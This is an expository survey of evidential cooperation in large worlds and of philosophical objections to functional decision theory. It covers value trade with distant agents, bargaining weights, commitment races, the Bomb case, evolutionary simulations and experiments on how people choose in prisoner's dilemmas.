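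## Trading values with distant agents, 2017 to 2026

Cotton-Barratt's counterfactual trade depends partly on whether people can trade across a very large universe. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that we can trade with any distant agents who reason about such choices as we do and care about what happens here, even if they are not our counterparts. In this exchange, known as a value trade, each side promotes the other's values in its own part of the universe. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but most writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

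### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld began with a variant of Hofstadter's postal game. Each of twenty people can either add $5 to her own winnings or add $2 to everyone else's. If all twenty are generous, each gets $38, and if all are selfish, each gets $5. They know that they think alike about such puzzles, so the superrational choice is to be generous. Oesterheld argued that we are in a similar position towards distant agents:

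1. The universe is probably so large that it contains many intelligent beings we can never observe or affect, and some of them think about choices like this one as we do.
2. Our decisions are therefore evidence of theirs.
3. Some of them want different things from us, because people can reason alike and still have different goals.
4. They care about what happens in our region, and we care about what happens in theirs.
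5. Each of us can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to our own.
6. If we serve their values here, we therefore have more reason to expect that they are serving ours there.

He imagined someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can create 1 more unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who also want art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things, but also of war and loneliness. She could relieve much of that suffering while losing little of the art. If the two women think alike, each has reason to promote what the other cares about.

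### Art and knowledge

Suppose that the people of one civilisation, the Artists, want as much art as possible to exist anywhere, and the people of another, the Scholars, want as much knowledge as possible. The Artists can make 2 units of art or 10 of knowledge, and the Scholars can make 2 units of knowledge or 10 of art. They have no contact. Between them they produce:

| | Scholars make art | Scholars make knowledge |
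|---|---|---|
| **Artists make knowledge** | 10 art, 10 knowledge | 0 art, 12 knowledge |
| **Artists make art** | 12 art, 0 knowledge | 2 art, 2 knowledge |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the Scholars do, there is more art if the Artists make art, and whatever the Artists do, there is more knowledge if the Scholars pursue knowledge. If both follow CDT, each gets 2 units of what it values. If each serves the other's values, each gets 10. The Artists give up 2 units of art by helping and get 10 if the Scholars help too, so helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the Scholars helping by more than 20 percentage points.

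Both sides gain because each is better at making what the other wants. Suppose instead that the Artists could make 10 units of art or 2 of knowledge, and the Scholars 10 of knowledge or 2 of art. Each would get 10 units of what it values by pursuing its own values, but only 2 if each made what the other wants. No mixture would leave both better off, so they would have nothing to gain by trading, however alike they were.

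Such a perfect match is less likely when returns diminish. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* describes one civilisation that cares only about happiness, where many people live in virtual realities they believe to be real, and another that cares only about truth, where many people live unhappy, ascetic lives. Each could do much to promote what the other values while giving up little of what it values itself. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, explains why this is common. If people have pursued only their own values and can shift their efforts gradually, they lose almost nothing they value by making a first small shift towards someone else's values.

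### One weighted sum

Oesterheld concluded that all participants should pursue the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each in their own region. A utility function is a numerical measure of how well an outcome satisfies a participant's values.

The argument for a weighted sum uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose someone wants a compromise goal that ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good for everyone. The theorem implies that her goal must be a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions.

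The weights must also be the same for everyone. Suppose that, at the margin, one civilisation can make 2 more units of knowledge by giving up 1 of art, while another can exchange them one for one. If the first makes 1 less art and 2 more knowledge, and the second makes 1.5 more art and 1.5 less knowledge, the total of each rises by half a unit. Such gains remain possible until both face the same rate of exchange, and they reach the same rate by maximising the same weighted sum. Treutlein proved this for cases where participants can vary their contributions smoothly and the value of each contribution doesn't depend on what the others contribute. The proof does not cover someone who cares about average happiness across the universe, because the value she places on a happy life here depends on how happy people are elsewhere.

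The Artists and Scholars have some leeway in how they weight art and knowledge, because they can make each only at fixed rates. Let w be the weight on art and 1 − w the weight on knowledge. The Artists make knowledge if w is below 5/6, and the Scholars make art if w is above 1/6, so any weight between those limits leads to a full exchange. But if the Artists set w at 0.9 and the Scholars set it at 0.5, both make art. The universe then contains 12 units of art and no knowledge, and the Scholars would have been better off not trying to cooperate.

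### Setting the weights

Oesterheld wanted weights that give every participant the same gain, but people with different values have no common unit in which to measure gains. He suggested scaling the utility functions so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objected with a two-player example. The first player can give up 1 unit of utility to raise the second's by 3. The second cannot help the first, but he can give up 1 unit to lower hers by 3. Their utilities already vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so they count equally in the sum. The sum is greatest when the first player helps the second and he does not harm her. He would not have harmed her anyway, so she loses by taking part and has no reason to do it.

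Treutlein therefore prefers to choose an outcome directly and work out the weights from it. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. In an example he adapted from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the total they both spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and if either person spends an amount s on them, that adds √(2s) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84.

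Nobody loses under this solution, no alternative would be better for everyone, and the result does not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's utility. If some participants kept their shares and the rest renegotiated, they would agree to the same terms again. Treutlein hopes that these properties make the solution a Schelling point, an option that people who cannot communicate each choose because they expect the others to. He adds that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, but concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and published first. The count reflects what economists on Earth study, which is limited evidence of what distant civilisations would choose.

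Treutlein also asked which outcomes are stable when each agent treats her own act as evidence about the others' acts. He used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a shared set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each agent does what has the best expected result, given that evidence. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, and so can any combination of actions that is at least as good for everyone as each pursuing only their own values. This includes the Nash solution but also many less equal arrangements, so an agent who knows that everyone reasons this way still doesn't know what terms to expect.

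### How many partners, and of what kind

Treutlein's full model adds uncertainty about who the distant agents are. He sorts them into types according to their values and opportunities. An agent of type t expects

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × the sum, over every type t′, of p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here n is the number of civilisations, p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other civilisation being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the value to type t of what a civilisation of type t′ does. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, because almost everything an agent cares about happens elsewhere.

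One of his examples shows why the size of the universe matters. There are two equally common types of civilisation, and all civilisations act alike. Each can produce either 2 units for each type or 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. By cooperating, an agent loses 1 unit at home. From each other civilisation, she loses 1 unit if it is of her type and gains 2 if it is not, which is an average gain of half a unit. With only one other civilisation, cooperating is worth 4 units to her and acting selfishly 4.5. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and acting selfishly 18.

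If the Artists decide to make knowledge, other art-loving civilisations that reason as they do will also stop making art, a loss that is easy to overlook. Let q be the proportion of Scholars among a large number of civilisations that reason this way. For each civilisation, the Artists expect to gain 10q units of art and lose 2(1 − q), so they should help only if q is more than 1/6. By the same reasoning, the Scholars should help only if Artists make up more than 1/6. If Scholars are rarer than that, the Artists can still gain by putting only part of their effort into knowledge. The Scholars then get worse terms because their values are uncommon.

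Differences in belief also reduce the gain. Each civilisation may reasonably take its own existence as evidence that its values are common, in which case both sides underestimate what the other can offer. Treutlein studied two types with equal resources and diminishing returns. If utility rises with the square root of the resources spent, the Nash solution gives:

| Each side's estimate of how common the other is | Resources each gives to the other's values | Gain from trade |
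|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain falls so quickly because each side gives less to the other and expects to find fewer partners. Treutlein found that the gain falls more slowly when returns diminish faster, in proportion to the logarithm of resources.

### Disagreement and early commitments

Partners who cannot talk may settle on different terms, even if each chooses a reasonable rule. Suppose that three participants have a surplus of 1 unit to divide, and that two of them have identical values. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the surplus to the shared values and one third to the third participant's values. Its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each participant the same fraction of their best possible result, so half the surplus goes to the shared values and half to the third participant's. Treutlein prefers the Nash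 solution because it counts both of the participants who share values, but the third participant has reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives their values a larger share.

*A sketch of acausal trade in practice* offers a way to handle this disagreement. Only a few bargaining rules may have good theoretical properties, so a civilisation could follow each rule in proportion to the number of other civilisations it expects to favour that rule. This depends on everyone having a similar picture of which civilisations exist. According to the essay, that would probably require a far more advanced science of societies.

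People may also unknowingly choose terms that suit themselves. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* calls this "superrationalizing" and illustrates it with two invented groups. The Straightforwardists have goals that most participants share, so they accept the crude rule of doing whatever benefits many value systems. The Complicatedists have unusual goals that are hard to serve, so they take special care of neglected minorities. Each group assumes that distant agents will adopt the same rule, but it chose that rule because of its own position. Agents in other positions don't have that reason to adopt it, so the group doesn't get the help it expects. To gain from the trade, each group needs a procedure that it would endorse whatever its values were.

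It may also be unclear what counts as cooperating. One agent might be able to pay $1 to give another $10, while the other can only hand over money dollar for dollar. They may also disagree about what each would do without a deal. Defenders of the idea answer that very different agents can still make the same abstract commitment to promote the combined values of everyone who makes it, and then work out what it requires of them. This makes their decisions more alike, but leaves open how much weight each agent's values should get.

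One side might try to get better terms by committing first. Suppose the Artists commit to putting only 30% of their effort into knowledge, whatever the Scholars do. If the Scholars take this as fixed and still make only art, the two sides produce 11.4 units of art and 3 of knowledge. The Scholars might accept, since they would get only 2 without a deal. But if the Scholars make the matching commitment, each side gets only 4.4 instead of 10. If each insists on its own terms and offers nothing until the other accepts them, both get 2. This contest to commit first is called a commitment race, and it rewards people for binding themselves before they have thought carefully about what others will do.

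Agents who reason alike have some protection, because an Artist who sees an advantage in committing early should expect the Scholars to see it too. The protection fails if one side is better placed to commit, or believes it is. Treutlein also notes that what an agent should expect of the others may depend on how she has committed herself to respond to them, so she can't work out her expectations before choosing. His colleague Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this difficulty with his own doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans.

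A compromise among everyone can also fail because a smaller group would do better alone. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable in this way. He proves that a stable arrangement always exists if contributions add up and a group that leaves must expect the least favourable response from the rest, short of deliberate threats. If the rest would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable arrangement.

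### Who is included

A distant agent counts as a partner only if her decision is linked to ours and her values extend to our region. The Artists can do nothing for someone in another galaxy who wants ice cream for herself, or for someone who cares only about her own planet. The trade therefore directly serves people's values, not their welfare. If the Scholars care about knowledge and not about their own comfort, the trade gives the Artists no reason to care about the Scholars' comfort.

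Humans, too, can gain from these trades only if they care about what happens far away. Someone who cares only about her family gains nothing from a trade whose only return is art made in a distant place. A reader of the introductory article *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* suggested that many people are sceptical of the idea because they care little about distant events. One of its writers agreed that this would limit the idea's practical relevance.

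Oesterheld agrees with Drescher that a partner need not be able to repay whoever helps her. One agent's choice may also be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. Alice should then help Charlie. If each of them helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Bob helps Alice, and Alice's choice to help Charlie is evidence that he will.

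Agents who would never cooperate on these grounds do not take part, and neither do creatures that make no such decisions. Their interests count only as far as the participants care about them, as in Cotton-Barratt's trade.

Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also recommends ensuring that our descendants and future AI systems cooperate with distant agents, since they should be better than we are at working out what those agents want. Treutlein adds that campaigning for one's own moral views may achieve less than it seems to, because it is evidence that people with opposing views are campaigning for theirs.

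### Correlation and shared functions

Under EDT, the Artists need only find that choosing to make knowledge is evidence that the Scholars make art. The evidence can be weak, but they must compare it with the evidence their choice provides about other Artists. If Artists and Scholars are equally common, the Artists should make knowledge only if their choice provides at least a fifth as much evidence about what Scholars do as about what other Artists do.

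Under FDT, the Scholars' choice must depend on the same decision function as the Artists'. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin argued that this requirement can prevent cooperation even between near-twins. Real agents can only approximate FDT, and two of them will probably do so in slightly different ways. When one agent considers what would happen if her procedure gave a different answer, she holds fixed everything that is not a consequence of that change. This includes her near-twin's answer, which comes from a different procedure, so she defects. Kollin recommends a version of FDT under which the two cooperate, because each asks how probable the other's answer is, given her own.

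A commenter on *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* concluded that if FDT links only exact copies, it can help them coordinate, but they have nothing to trade because they already share the same values. Value trade needs agents who decide alike but want different things. FDT doesn't rule out such agents in principle, since Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that systems of different design can compute the same function, but this leaves open whether real agents are ever alike enough.

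EDT and FDT can also give different advice when a correlation has nothing to do with reasoning, as in the smoking lesion problem. If civilisations on wet planets tended to be generous for some biological reason, a follower of EDT who didn't know her planet's climate history might treat her own generosity as a sign of theirs, but a follower of FDT would not.

EDT and FDT differ again, as with the transparent boxes, if the Artists already know that the Scholars are making art. Under EDT the Artists then make art too, so they may do better to commit themselves before finding out. Under FDT they still make knowledge, provided the Scholars' choice depended on the same function. Treutlein built his model for EDT but believes it also applies to other theories that take account of links between similar agents.

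### Small chances, unknown effects and infinity

Critics also worry that the idea relies on tiny probabilities of enormous effects. Defenders answer that a weak link to each distant agent can still add up to a large total effect. Suppose a million civilisations each have an independent one in a thousand chance of deciding as we do. The number that do is almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. This answer fails if the chances are not independent. Someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that any such links exist, and that they are common if they do, should conclude that they will most likely influence nobody.

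A related argument is meant for people who doubt EDT. If EDT is correct, our choices matter far more, because they are evidence about so many other agents. Treutlein mentions the view that even a little belief in EDT may therefore be enough reason to take the trade seriously. Someone nearly certain of CDT can object that this relies on tiny probabilities in the same way. Many defenders share that discomfort, but reply that nobody should be so certain of CDT.

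Another objection is that in a large enough universe, our choices might be linked to events we cannot imagine, with effects that could be very good or very bad. The reply is that any such links exist whether or not anyone tries to trade, so ignoring the trade would not avoid them. This shows that the problem is not unique to value trade, but it doesn't help anyone estimate whether the trade will do more good than harm.

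The universe is most likely to contain the right partners if it is infinite, but then it may already contain infinite amounts of both art and knowledge. By ordinary arithmetic, adding 10 units of art in each of infinitely many places gives the same total as adding 2, so the Artists would have no reason to prefer the trade. Some ways of comparing infinite worlds avoid this result, such as comparing totals within ever larger regions, but they all have difficulties. Treutlein assumed a finite number of agents and expects that a solution to these problems would leave his conclusions intact. He was more concerned that agents and values might form a continuous range, which could create new problems that his model does not capture.

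## Objections to treating similar agents as one decision, 2018 to 2026

A player who cooperates with her twin treats someone else's choice as varying with her own, and so does an Artist who makes knowledge for distant Scholars. Few academic philosophers accept this way of choosing. Schwarz explained why in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but philosophers continued to criticise it.

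### Giving up a sure gain

Schwarz imagines a blackmail victim who can keep a ruinous secret hidden by paying $1 once. Her blackmailer is very good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and she knows she will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that the victim already faces a blackmailer, so avoiding one isn't among her options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

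*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presented a higher-stakes case called Bomb. The last person left in the universe faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulation took the right one. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion and left a note explaining all this.

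An FDT agent takes the left box. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. Suppose she counts burning to death as a loss of D dollars. A policy of taking Left costs her D ÷ 10^24 dollars on average, and taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10^26, and anyone who would accept the ordinary risks of a car journey to save $100 values her life at far less than that.

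MacAskill objects that this breaks a rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what she would get from each option should choose the best one for her. The woman can see the bomb, so she knows taking Left will kill her.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied that a decision problem is incomplete until someone specifies how people come to face it. He would judge agents by how they do across the whole setup, including the predictor's error rate. Among a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one faces a bomb and the rest pay nothing, while nearly everyone who would take Right pays $100.

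MacAskill thought that judging choices by earlier beliefs would lead to absurd results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but tasted both and preferred hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answered that the best plan in advance is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This reply works because nobody fills the sandwiches according to a prediction of her choice, so her best plan and her best act agree. Bomb is unusual because a predictor does act on such a prediction, which allows the two to conflict.

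A reader of the critique noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. If the simulated woman sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb pays $100 and lives. She and MacAskill disagree only if the simulated woman also sees a bomb. The woman then can't tell from what she sees whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, whichever she is, she should take Right, because a simulation has nothing to lose by its choice. She has reason to take Left only if she would want, as the simulation, to save the real woman $100. The reader concluded that updateless reasoning forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. On this reading, the agent must already care about her copies, because the calculation doesn't produce that concern.

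The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued similarly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that a selfish person who thought she might be the simulation would have no reason to benefit the person outside it. One defender of FDT accepted this and said they were not selfish in that way. The defender gave the example of a man who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, the man wants that copy to choose the two scoops, but the copy will take the one scoop if he cares only about himself.

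The Bomb case is a weaker objection to cooperation between twins than to FDT as a whole. Twins choose without knowing each other's moves, so neither has a guaranteed payoff to give up. A person could take the right-hand box because she can see the bomb, and still treat her twin's choice as varying with her own. MacDermott and colleagues' "updateful" FDT agent does both. But such a person would have to give up some other kinds of cooperation. She would not pay Parfit's driver, and, unlike Drescher's Ann, she would not help someone once she knew her own helper had already acted.

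### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Critics say that Demski's reply changes the subject. MacAskill compares decision theory with chess, where the aim is to checkmate the opponent, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out early. Likewise, CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, and such a theory need not specify how to decide. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which way of deciding would bring an agent the most over her life. The answer depends on her surroundings. For example, she would do better with any other theory if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

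Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the distinction with a world in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those he predicts would painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit. It is plainly good to be such a person. But once she has been awake for thirty years, she gains nothing by cutting off her leg, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be irrational to do it.

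Defenders reply that his conclusion follows from his definition, since he applies the word "rational" only to acts judged at the moment of choice. They add that a follower of CDT who could choose her decision theory before any predictor examined her would often choose a different one. Critics can accept this, as Parfit and Kavka did in the earlier debates, and neither side has found a new argument that should persuade the other.

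Yudkowsky and Soares also defend FDT on the grounds that its agents end up richer. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers end up richer. Defenders call this unfair, because anyone can invent a world that punishes the followers of a given theory. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in the problem itself. Schwarz doubts that this restriction is neutral. By a causal theorist's standards, even Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

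Schwarz distinguishes two ways to compare how well agents do. The first averages over a whole population and counts how often each kind of agent gets into good situations. Selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on this measure. The second compares how agents do once they are in a given situation, however they got there. Here CDT agents generally do better, since they pay the blackmailer and take the extra thousand. Schwarz prefers the second measure but says he can't prove that it is the right one. Comparing payoffs therefore doesn't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about which outcomes to compare.

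Schwarz also looked for a case in which FDT agents do worse by either measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance he wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So, following FDT, he has children and is miserable.

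A commenter objected that the story can't be consistent. If every ancestor reasoned the same way and each existed only because the one before had children, some first ancestor must have had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he never meant the links to be certain, so nothing in the case is impossible. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the example is still aimed mainly at the refusal to update, as Bomb is. A man who takes his own existence as given has nothing to gain from his father's choice, even if the two reason alike.

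MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, is to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts and character. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is then the right act, yet the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates. He thinks this gives us everything we want from FDT, and it does for the hitchhiker, whose character the driver can read. But his reasons for being a cooperator are that a person may play repeatedly, that their past conduct affects their later opportunities, and that others can tell what they are like. None of these reasons applies to a twin in a sealed room or to a civilisation beyond all contact, so global CDT doesn't give an agent a reason to cooperate with them.

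### Caring about the other player

Schwarz suggests a different way to get cooperation. In his version of the twin dilemma, Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she considers only the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. She never does worse by staying silent, so CDT is enough to get her to cooperate. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her.

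Schwarz says that if he wanted to build an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. Defenders of FDT object that he is changing what the agent wants instead of saying how it can get what it wants. Schwarz agrees and says this is the point of his proposal, since agents who care about others may do better for themselves than egoists do, and evolution could have produced such agents.

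This is a rival explanation of why people cooperate with those like them, and under it, they value each other's good for its own sake. It also applies to people who think nothing like them.

### Imagining a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no full account of the link, because it requires an agent to imagine a mathematical function returning something it doesn't return. Schwarz explains why this gap is serious. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an FDT agent who reasoned that way could conclude that one-boxing would bring her a million, that it would bring her nothing, and that the box would contain a round square.

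The agent might instead draw only some of the conclusions. She would then be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, so her beliefs would no longer obey the ordinary laws of probability. She would also have to decide whether her function, if it gave a different answer to this problem, would still give the same answers to others. If not, FDT might recommend one act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

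Schwarz asks why an agent deciding whether to cooperate with her twin needs to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, which is possible because such agents can exist. This is simpler, but she can conclude that her twin cooperates only if the supposition covers him as well, and someone still has to specify whom it covers.

The best reply is that EDT and CDT face the same difficulty. Demski points out that an agent who is a computer program may be able to prove what she will do, and must then consider acts she knows she won't perform. That is a real problem for a follower of EDT or CDT who knows her own code very well. For most agents, though, a causal theorist can imagine a different act without imagining different mathematics, which an FDT agent has to do every time she compares two options.

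### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

Even if the impossible supposition makes sense, an agent still has to know who else is running her algorithm, and MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret its output.

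Philosophers have tried to say when a physical process performs a given computation, usually by mapping its physical states onto the steps of the computation. MacAskill observes that on most such accounts, one process can perform very many computations at once, so some part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's decision function. To imagine a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy, and the change in its value could outweigh everything she was deciding about.

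Some defenders think the philosopher David Chalmers's account is strict enough to tell real implementations from accidental ones. One of them would call the two calculators the same algorithm with different labels. Another offers a practical test, under which two systems are linked if working out one's output helps in working out the other's. This defender imagines twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room, written in two programming languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Each twin can prove that neither the colour nor the swap affects the result, and so can infer from "I cooperate" that the other cooperates too.

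That answer is convincing when translation can remove the differences between twins, as it can with the calculators. It doesn't help much with people, because nobody knows how to translate one person's reasoning into another's. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's, and sees nothing that could determine the answer.

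MacAskill adds that predictors seldom need an agent's algorithm to predict its choice. A predictor could do better than chance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or by painting a box the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should then take both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence, argues for one-boxing from the assumption that the agent and predictor depend on the same function. The inference is sound, but MacAskill's objection is that the assumption is false in most cases where someone can predict an agent's choice. Demski suggested accepting this and taking both boxes in those cases. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since people who favour one box don't usually ask how the predictor works.

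He also describes a series of cases that starts with a lesion, which affects both an agent's choice and the contents of the box, and ends with a predictor. Each step makes the process slightly more like an agent making predictions. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that so small a physical change could matter so much. An agent who is unsure whether a process is running her function can avoid a sudden jump in confidence by raising the probability a little at each step, but she still needs to know what it means for a process to run her function.

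### How similar is similar enough

Let p be the chance that the other player's choice matches mine, whichever I make. With the payoffs in Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, as in Lewis's version, cooperating pays only if p exceeds 0.5005. The same calculation for other payoffs gives much higher figures. The last column gives the probability that the other player is running my function, if a player who isn't running it cooperates half the time:

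| Payoffs | Chance of a match must exceed | Probability of a shared function must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's twins | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Hofstadter's letter | 0.714 | 0.43 |
| Schwarz's prison terms | 0.714 | 0.43 |
| Critch's game | 0.75 | 0.5 |

People can seldom do as much good while giving up as little as the twins can. When the benefit to others is only two or three times what the agent gives up, a faint resemblance between the agents isn't enough to justify cooperating.

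An FDT agent can't estimate p by watching many pairs of similar people and counting how often they choose alike, though a follower of EDT can do roughly that. Suppose half the population carries a gene. Carriers cooperate 90% of the time and others 10%, and everyone plays against a sibling who has the gene if and only if they do. Siblings will then choose alike 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, whichever choice one of them makes, which is above every threshold in the table.

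Someone who doesn't know whether she has the gene should therefore cooperate under EDT. Under FDT, she asks what her sibling would do if her function returned something else. If the gene acts on each of them separately, and not through reasoning they share, her sibling's choice would not change, so she defects. If the gene instead gave both siblings the same way of reasoning, an FDT agent would cooperate, but the observer's counts might be identical, so she can't tell from them which situation she is in.

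Bentham's Bulldog considers two ways around this. FDT could use what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm cooperates, but it would then be updateless EDT and would advise against smoking in the smoking lesion case, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Or it could count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. He answers the second by adding an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now evidence of what an algorithm did, but giving up smoking still wouldn't improve her health.

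He also describes a more direct puzzle. Suppose I am playing against someone whose mind has been identical to mine until now, and who is going to defect. It seems best for me to defect too. But if I do, we are running the same algorithm, so I should cooperate. If I cooperate, we turn out to be running different algorithms, so I should defect. A defender can reply that an algorithm also covers situations that haven't arisen yet, so two people with identical pasts may have had different algorithms all along. This removes the contradiction, but it means that even an identical past doesn't show that they run the same algorithm.

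### FDT agents in evolving populations

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to get past the philosophical dispute by simulating competition between agents with different strategies. He had 10,000 agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as followers of CDT would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time.

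FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. In each generation, more successful agents were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and Topper randomly changed the type of one agent in a thousand. FDT agents came to dominate, and did so again in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

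When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to do better once it was right about 65% of the time. When CDT agents made up 90% of the initial population, FDT agents still won in the end, but they began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Without the random changes of type, the ratio stayed near nine to one, so chance rather than success made FDT agents common enough to benefit from cooperating. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have the same difficulty when there are few of them.

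Topper's result depends heavily on how he designed his simulation. He programmed his FDT agents to choose alike whenever they receive the same signal, so the simulation can't show that the choices of agents who merely resemble each other are linked in this way. He also didn't include a defector that looks like an FDT agent. If the signal misidentified such a defector as an FDT agent 90% of the time, the defector would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against one another. Topper himself mentions the oddity that even when only FDT agents remain, they defect whenever the signal is wrong, although they know it must be wrong.

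The simulation gives some reason to doubt Schwarz's alternative. With these payoffs, an agent who valued the other's winnings as much as her own would always cooperate, and unconditional cooperators did worst. To survive in the simulation, a caring agent would have to care more selectively or be able to choose her partners. But reproductive success doesn't make a choice rational. A causal decision theorist can agree that cooperative dispositions spread and still hold that each cooperator would have got more by defecting.

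### How people choose

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Sometimes a student learned the other player's choice before choosing. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

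Shafir and Tversky attributed this pattern to what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, without really believing that it can. A student who reasons "if I cooperate, someone like me probably will too" loses that reason once he knows what the other has done. Concern for the other player doesn't explain the pattern, because a student who cooperated out of concern would have at least as much reason to do so on learning that the other had cooperated.

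EDT fits this better than FDT does. Under EDT, a player who knows the other's move defects, because his own choice is no longer evidence about it. An FDT agent who believed that the other player shared her decision function would still cooperate, just as she leaves the thousand dollars in the transparent box in Newcomb's problem. Most students defected even when they didn't know the other player's move, as did fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends.

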